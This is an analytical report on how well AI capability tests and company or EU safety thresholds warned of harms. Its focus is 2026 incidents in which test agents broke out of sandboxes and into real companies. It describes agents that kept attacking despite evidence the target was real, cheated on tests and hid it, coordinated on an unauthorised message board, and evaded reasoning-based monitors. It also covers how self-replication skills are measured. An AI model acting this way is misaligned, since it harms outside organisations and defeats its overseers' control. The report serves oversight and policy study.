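When Grok's new image model arrived in July 2025, testers could have checked whether Grok would produce sexualised edits of photographs of consenting adults. The test would have needed to cover disguised requests and the public @Grok account as well as the image model. If the safeguards were already as weak as they proved in December, it would have given about five months' warning. Regular sampling of Grok's output would have given less notice but could have revealed the wave of such edits within days of its start.

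Persuasion trials and time horizons would not have singled out the Russian operation, because its success depended on forged documents and human employees. Platforms and news outlets could have given earlier warning by tracing how far claims from newly created organisations spread. To find out when agents could run such an operation themselves, evaluators could have them build and maintain a network of accounts on a simulated platform that tries to remove those accounts. Comparing the results with the same agents' time horizons would show whether this general measure gives any warning of the hazard.

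## Agents that entered real systems in 2026

Breaking into a company's network takes more independent work than arguing with a voter, so tests of general agentic skills should be more informative about it. In 2026 agents broke into real organisations several times, often while their developers were testing them. Analysts can therefore compare earlier test results with actual harm instead of with other test results.

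### The break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions the models took between 9 and 13 July.

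The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems. In August it found a fourth, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online.

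| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
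| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |

In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

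Other developers had similar incidents. The OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

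The dates of these announcements are a poor guide to when such incidents became common. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, and Anthropic found it seven months later. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Part of the apparent rise in incidents after July therefore came from companies starting to look for them.

### What the tests had shown beforehand

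The January break-in happened before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so there were no published scores for that model that could have been used to anticipate it. Later results were mixed. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the released version, but the model never completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network. Real targets can be much easier than that network, so the model's failure there should not have reassured evaluators about real companies. In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed first, the models exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords and needed no complex techniques.

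For the other models, the general measures were missing or uninformative. METR had published no time horizon for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5's score on Anthropic's capability index was in line with the earlier growth rate, which gave no reason to expect unusual trouble. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

The cheating was a better warning. On 26 June, 13 days before the Hugging Face break-in began, METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's unusually high cheating rate and attempts at concealment. But a warning based on cheating alone would have applied to almost every developer. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that at least one in six successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, and that every frontier model in a set of AISI tests cheated or tried to.

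OpenAI had more specific signs. According to the Center for AI Safety, from May OpenAI's agents in separate hacking tests left messages for one another and helped each other finish. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and that OpenAI kept testing. In June METR had taken some comfort from OpenAI's record of catching misbehaviour, but in this case the company did not act in time on a problem that had been noticed.

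METR had also given a public warning in May, two months before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. As Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recounts, the report concluded that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to run without people's knowledge or permission. The report covered ordinary work inside the companies, so it did not predict a break-in during a hacking test, but it drew attention to what agents were willing to do and what they could access, which a time horizon does not measure.

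### RepliBench and the skills for replication

Some hazard tests had measured agents' ability to operate outside a developer's control. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) built AISI's *RepliBench* benchmark around four parts of autonomous replication: copying a model's weights out of a secure system, getting money and other resources, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. They tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

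The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task, and on 9 families when tested on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because an agent that succeeds 6.7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if they are independent. To replicate, an agent would also have to complete all four parts in a single attempt.

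Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still just below METR's one-hour bound on general tasks, which suggested that it could not yet complete a whole dangerous task. RepliBench showed which parts of one it could already do. The two results are compatible, but the list of parts is more useful to someone deciding which obstacles to strengthen.

AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% for 2023 models to about 60% for 2025 models. It thought real attempts were still unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. The tests assign the task, so their scores don't measure how inclined models are to replicate unprompted.

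Mythos 5 needed some of the same skills when it tried to publish its package. It could not find money to pay for a phone number, but it eventually registered an account another way. However, Anthropic found that none of the models in the first three cases had copied itself out of the company's systems, so those break-ins do not contradict METR's 2025 forecast that rogue replication was unlikely.

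### Skill, propensity and exposure

An agent enters an outside system if it has a way to reach the system, chooses to attack and succeeds. A simple model multiplies these factors:

incidents = runs × exposure × propensity × skill

Exposure is the share of runs in which an agent can reach vulnerable outside systems. Propensity is the chance that an agent with such access attacks one of them, and skill is the chance that the attack succeeds. The table gives invented figures for 100,000 runs.

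| Situation | Exposure | Propensity | Skill | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 40% | 2 |
| Wider access | 1% | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| More reckless model | 0.1% | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Perfect hacking skill | 0.1% | 5% | 100% | 5 |

Widening access from 0.1% to 1% of runs raises the number of incidents tenfold without any gain in skill. Perfect skill would multiply incidents by only 2.5, because 40% of attacks already succeed. Once agents can break into the easiest targets, more skill adds few successful attacks on them, but it makes better-defended organisations vulnerable.

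AISI's incident gives a rough combined estimate of the last two factors, propensity and skill. Every run had internet access, so exposure was close to 100%, and the rate was 9 in 43, or 21%. If Mythos 5 behaved the same way in 100,000 runs and 0.1% of them had internet access, about 21 runs would have harmful consequences. The estimate applies only to similar hacking tasks with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

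The danger from an AI system also depends on how well its target is secured. At a Senate hearing in September, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

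The three factors can affect one another, though. Anthropic's models found a connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI's models created their own by exploiting an unknown flaw, so their skill increased their exposure. A general or cyber score would therefore be more relevant to the number of incidents than the table suggests. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack as agents improve.

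### Models that discounted the evidence

Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour differs from what its developers intend. Its models had been wrongly told that they were offline, and hacking tests often contain realistic details. In September Anthropic revised that view after finding that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

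Researchers showed the tool results from the incident individually to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model clearly acknowledged such a sign in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but seldom did so while pursuing its goal.

The researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

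Reminders about which systems were in scope soon lost their effect. A reminder immediately before the next action stopped the model 90% of the time, compared with 40% for one placed three turns earlier. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its package. The persistence that helps an agent complete long tasks may therefore also lead it to continue after an instruction to stop. An agent's time horizon rises with that persistence and isn't lowered when the agent uses it against the wrong target.

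Models with similar skill behaved differently. Anthropic considered the internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but the research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. This may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and the newer Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had this lower rate even though it scored higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

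Propensity tests had also failed to give warning. Before release, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems, though it has since added one. Some of its monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

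### Low risk because of limited capability

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

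Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had also argued that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining dangers. If METR had found those arguments convincing, it could have expected some protection to remain as models improved, whereas protection that comes from limited ability disappears as ability grows.

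METR's judgement makes it more important to measure general skill well, because developers need to know when that protection is running out. But METR's time-horizon estimates were unavailable or unreliable for much of mid-2026.

The margin may already have been small for some dangers. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had far more access for this review than for its October review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

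The break-ins show that models too weak to cause a catastrophe can still harm real organisations. They do not refute METR's judgement, which concerned catastrophes. Limited general skill may restrict how serious an incident can become, but the number of smaller incidents also depends on how many agents are running, what they can access and how readily they attack.

Groups of agents weaken the argument further. Agents worked alone in each of Anthropic's incidents, but hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A time horizon normally describes one agent's attempts at a task. If agents can divide a long attack and share what they learn, the group may succeed at something no member could do alone. Evaluators who rely on agents' limited capability would have to measure groups as well.

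### What METR told the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide the cheating. Liu reports that Painter called the break-in an "offshoot" of that larger effort. An evaluator looking only for attempts to attack outside companies would have missed the earlier stages.

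*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers patterns across the industry and how to anticipate further incidents. Painter told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. After the breach, METR also called for incident tracking and independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder.

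For its own records, METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness covers what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Anthropic's four cases involved serious overreach but, by the company's account, no concealment, while OpenAI's involved both. A rise in either rating among minor incidents could give warning even if agents' general skills had not changed.

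Such records would be more useful with a count of the runs in which agents had access to outside systems. Without that count, if a company reports twice as many incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents have become more likely to cause incidents or it has run them more often. Another problem, which Senator Andy Kim raised at the hearing, is that companies may never report many incidents publicly.

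Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, recommended stronger monitoring and independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Giving evaluators earlier access might help explain where a propensity comes from. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they excluded earlier incidents during training. Yet IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that people had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to such an incident.

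## General and hazard-specific triggers in company policies and EU law

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy with capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the company would strengthen its precautions. Each policy originally had a threshold for autonomy or self-replication. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies removed that threshold but kept thresholds for particular dangers and for AI that automates AI research. The EU's AI Act instead starts from a general measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. If a developer uses enough, it has to assess the model for several dangers.

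According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company policies also served as a foundation for the EU Act and for state laws in California and New York.

### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required ASL-3 protections for a model with early abilities for autonomous replication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It also added a threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up progress.

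The checkpoint was meant to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold. If a model could do the software tasks, Anthropic planned to test for the full threshold, decide what safeguards that threshold required and consider adding other dangers to its list. The company also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by then. Reaching the checkpoint did not automatically limit the model.

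Anthropic said it made the change because it had chosen the original threshold while still learning about the threats, and no longer believed that those early abilities required ASL-3. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had "downgraded" the threshold and that the new policy fixed almost nothing in advance. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic did not give the analysis behind its conclusion about the early abilities.

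In practice, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 security because of Opus 4's biology results, while the model's software results were still mixed. As later models improved, the company looked for other evidence about autonomy. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That commitment is itself a general trigger, since it depends on overall ability and leads to an analysis of one danger.

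The 2024 policy had another general trigger for running the hazard tests. Anthropic would assess a model fully if its results on automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed progress equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic had lengthened this interval from three months after finding that such frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

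This policy set no threshold for hacking. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing it and to consider tiered access or a phased release for models that were good at hacking. The company left out persuasion because it thought persuasion was not yet understood well enough.

### Version 3 and the research threshold

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. In February 2026, version 3 of its policy separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

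Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI that could carry out sabotage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview met this description and that several earlier models probably did too. Including access improves on a measure of general skill alone, because the break-ins of 2026 depended heavily on what agents could reach.

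The fourth is the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic monitors partly with the slope ratio. It also serves as a warning of the other dangers, because faster AI research could make all of them develop very quickly. Under the July wording, a model meets the threshold if it could replace the research staff at up to five times their cost. A doubling in the rate of progress also meets it if AI plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

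Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's gain. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9², or 81-fold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private August report. In the same example, that speedup would give a gain of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, and a noisy measurement could not distinguish this from 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

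In July, Anthropic also decided not to count the threshold as crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown, because the trend might simply continue. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

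Acting on expectations avoids the delay in measuring progress from finished models. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR's public assessment could not include the company's forecasts for future models.

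Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plan includes ambitious security research, more thorough alignment tests and comprehensive logs of AI development. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. If Anthropic removes important information from a risk report on models that cross the threshold, it must also obtain an outside review of the report. However, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

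At the end of November, Anthropic went further than this plan and paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

None of the four thresholds covers hacking. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, it noted that its policy did not require this. The limited release resembled the phased access that the 2024 policy had suggested for models good at hacking, but the company had to make the decision case by case. A list of specific dangers can therefore miss an important one, even if the company has been testing for it for years.

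### OpenAI's autonomy category

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI included autonomy because it would let people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to obstacles, and because a model would need autonomy to escape, improve itself or acquire resources.

The framework had four levels of autonomy, from "Low" to "Critical". A "Medium" model could reliably do most coding tasks that an OpenAI engineer could. A "High" model could carry out new machine-learning projects that would take a research engineer more than a month. A "Critical" model could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction, steal its own weights or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI would release only models rated "Medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only models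 rated "High" or below.

OpenAI's system cards show when each category first reached "Medium". Persuasion reached it with GPT-4o in August 2024, weapons with o1-preview in September, autonomy with o3-mini in January 2025 and cybersecurity with the Deep Research agent in February. Autonomy, the general category, therefore reached it about four months after weapons and one month before cybersecurity. OpenAI defined "Medium" separately for each category, so this order partly reflects where it set the thresholds, but the stronger alarms that followed came in the same order.

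In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the autonomy category with AI self-improvement and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It now tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which cover capabilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet those criteria. OpenAI still studies these capabilities but has set no thresholds for them that would hold back a release.

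OpenAI rates a model "High" in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. For "Critical", the leading indicator is an agent that is better than people at research. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The distinction is useful because the agent could exist before its work had sped up progress.

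The change leaves a gap for agents that can work independently for a long time but are not especially good at AI research. An agent that ran a fraud operation for weeks might not fall into any tracked category. OpenAI would presumably reply that autonomy becomes dangerous through specific activities, such as hacking, and that the framework should track those. Tracking activities is reasonable for known dangers but gives no protection against ones OpenAI has not listed.

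### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind tries to get early warning from the hazard tests themselves. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. For each level, the company designs tests that trigger an alert when a model might reach that level before the next round of testing. It originally aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

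The safety margin has to be at least as large as the progress expected between rounds:

alert score = critical score − largest expected gain before the next test

Suppose a model reaches the critical level for hacking when it solves 80% of a set of challenges, and models gain at most 15 percentage points between rounds of testing. The alert should then be set at 65%. A model that scores 67% triggers the alert, and the company has until the next round to prepare. But if one model scores 60% and the next scores 85%, the company gets no warning before a model passes the critical level. The exploit results for Mythos Preview show that such jumps happen.

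Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's alert for hacking in spring 2025. The company thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity at launch in February 2026. The companies define their levels differently, but the comparison suggests that a hazard test can give many months of warning if its alert threshold is low enough.

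The main advantage over a general measure is that Google does not have to assume hacking or biology skills rise with general ones. But Google needs a separate test, critical level and safety margin for every danger. The framework originally also had a critical level for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google dropped that level in February 2025.

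### The EU's compute threshold

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

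The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the limit or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, based on factors that include how autonomous the model is, what tools it can use and how many users it has. General agentic skill can therefore contribute to a designation, but it doesn't automatically trigger any legal obligation.

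Once a model is in this group, its developer must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it must assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Under the Code, autonomy, long-term planning and tool use count as possible sources of these risks.

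A false alarm means more evaluations and paperwork for the developer, but does not ban the model. The more serious problem is that a fixed limit gradually covers more models without distinguishing between them. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The Commission can change the limit, but a higher one would exclude smaller models that may be just as capable because training methods keep improving.

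A persuasive model can fall well below the EU limit on training computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, so Meta needed roughly 7 × 10^23 operations to train it, about a fourteenth of the limit. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues made this small model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Extra computation during use, which lengthened GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon for hacking, also does not count toward the total.

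Biological design models can fall outside the rule because they usually need less computation to train and may not count as general-purpose. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order tried to cover such models by setting its reporting threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10^26 for most other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

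### Karnofsky's tripwires

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to explain how to choose such thresholds, which companies had mostly published without describing their methods. A tripwire is a model ability that triggers an if-then commitment, under which the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Karnofsky, who wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

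Karnofsky thinks a good tripwire marks an ability that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly cause enormous damage. He looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The necessary protections should also be difficult enough to require advance planning, and the description of the ability should be precise enough to guide a test. The damage has to remain likely after society responds. Large-scale fraud may not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents.

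Karnofsky proposed six tripwires, including two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, and one for a large fall in the cost of persuasion, measured, for example, by spending per vote changed. The persuasion tripwire would detect a chatbot that persuades no better than a canvasser but costs far less, whereas trials that measure only changes in opinion would miss the difference in cost.

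The sixth tripwire is for automated AI research, which Karnofsky also wanted to use as an early indicator. He expected AI to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because developers would train for it, experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical. Success at AI research would also be evidence of general skill in solving problems and coordinating complex projects. Karnofsky therefore left out some other research tripwires, such as one for robotics. He listed separate tripwires for planning, coordination and evading oversight only as a further possibility.

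Events since then support keeping the specific tripwires as well. Anthropic said it had met its research threshold about 18 months after it strengthened its biological safeguards and seven months after it withheld Mythos Preview. A lower research threshold would have given earlier warning, but it might also have been met long before models posed any other danger. Karnofsky's forecast about other fields of research is harder to judge because Anthropic has so far evaluated this threshold only for AI research.

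Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For biological weapons, novices would attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, with and without AI. Developers could then use tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. Active Site's laboratory trial was close to this design, but its results came too late for the decision about Opus 4. A limit eval may therefore be more useful for checking the easier tests than for deciding about a particular release.

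### Arguments for and against a general trigger

The table compares the triggers by what sets them off, what a false alarm costs and what they would miss if used alone.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Cost of a false alarm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 checkpoint | Success on many 2–8 hour software tasks | More tests and earlier security work | Weapons advice, persuasion |
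| Anthropic, 2026 research threshold | A model that could replace research staff, or progress at twice the normal rate because of AI | Extensive logging, security research and possibly outside review | Hacking, and AI help that only offsets a slowdown |
| OpenAI, 2023 autonomy category | "High": machine-learning projects worth over a month of an engineer's time | A blocked release | Harms in which a person does the long work |
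| OpenAI, 2025 self-improvement category | "High": help equal to an engineer for every researcher | Stronger security | Autonomous fraud and other work outside AI research |
| Google DeepMind, early-warning tests | A score somewhat below a critical level | More frequent tests and earlier safeguards | Dangers without a test, and large jumps |
| EU compute threshold | More than 10^25 training operations | Notification, evaluations and paperwork | Small or narrow models, and gains from computation during use |

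Lower cost is the most practical argument for a general trigger, as it was for METR's 2024 protocol. Estimating training compute costs even less than running METR's tests. A general trigger can also come earlier. Anthropic chose its checkpoint because a model would have to pass it on the way to both automated research and autonomous replication. Karnofsky considered tripwires for planning and coordination because AI systems with those skills could take on large projects whose risks are hard to predict. A list of known dangers may not cover such projects.

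A general trigger is also harder to avoid. A company could lower its model's biology score by removing virology papers from the training data, and the product would be almost as useful to most customers. Lowering the model's general ability would make the product worse at everything. This argument is weaker for the EU's rule, because a company can stay under a compute limit by training more efficiently.

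Anthropic abandoned its first autonomy threshold because it considered the threshold too blunt. It would have required expensive protections for abilities that did not justify them. General tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview saturated many of its most objective evaluations, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic still had to decide whether the model crossed its thresholds, but the evidence was harder for outsiders to check.

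How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the trigger sets off. Anthropic's retesting rule and the EU's compute limit both use a general measure to decide which models need closer examination for particular dangers. After a false alarm, the developer loses some time and money on tests. Anthropic's 2023 threshold tied stronger protections directly to general ability, so a mistake would have been more expensive. Neither approach helps with a model that never sets off the general trigger, such as a small biological design tool, unless regulators set a separate limit for such models.

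According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic suggested in its October roadmap that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the overall pace of AI development.
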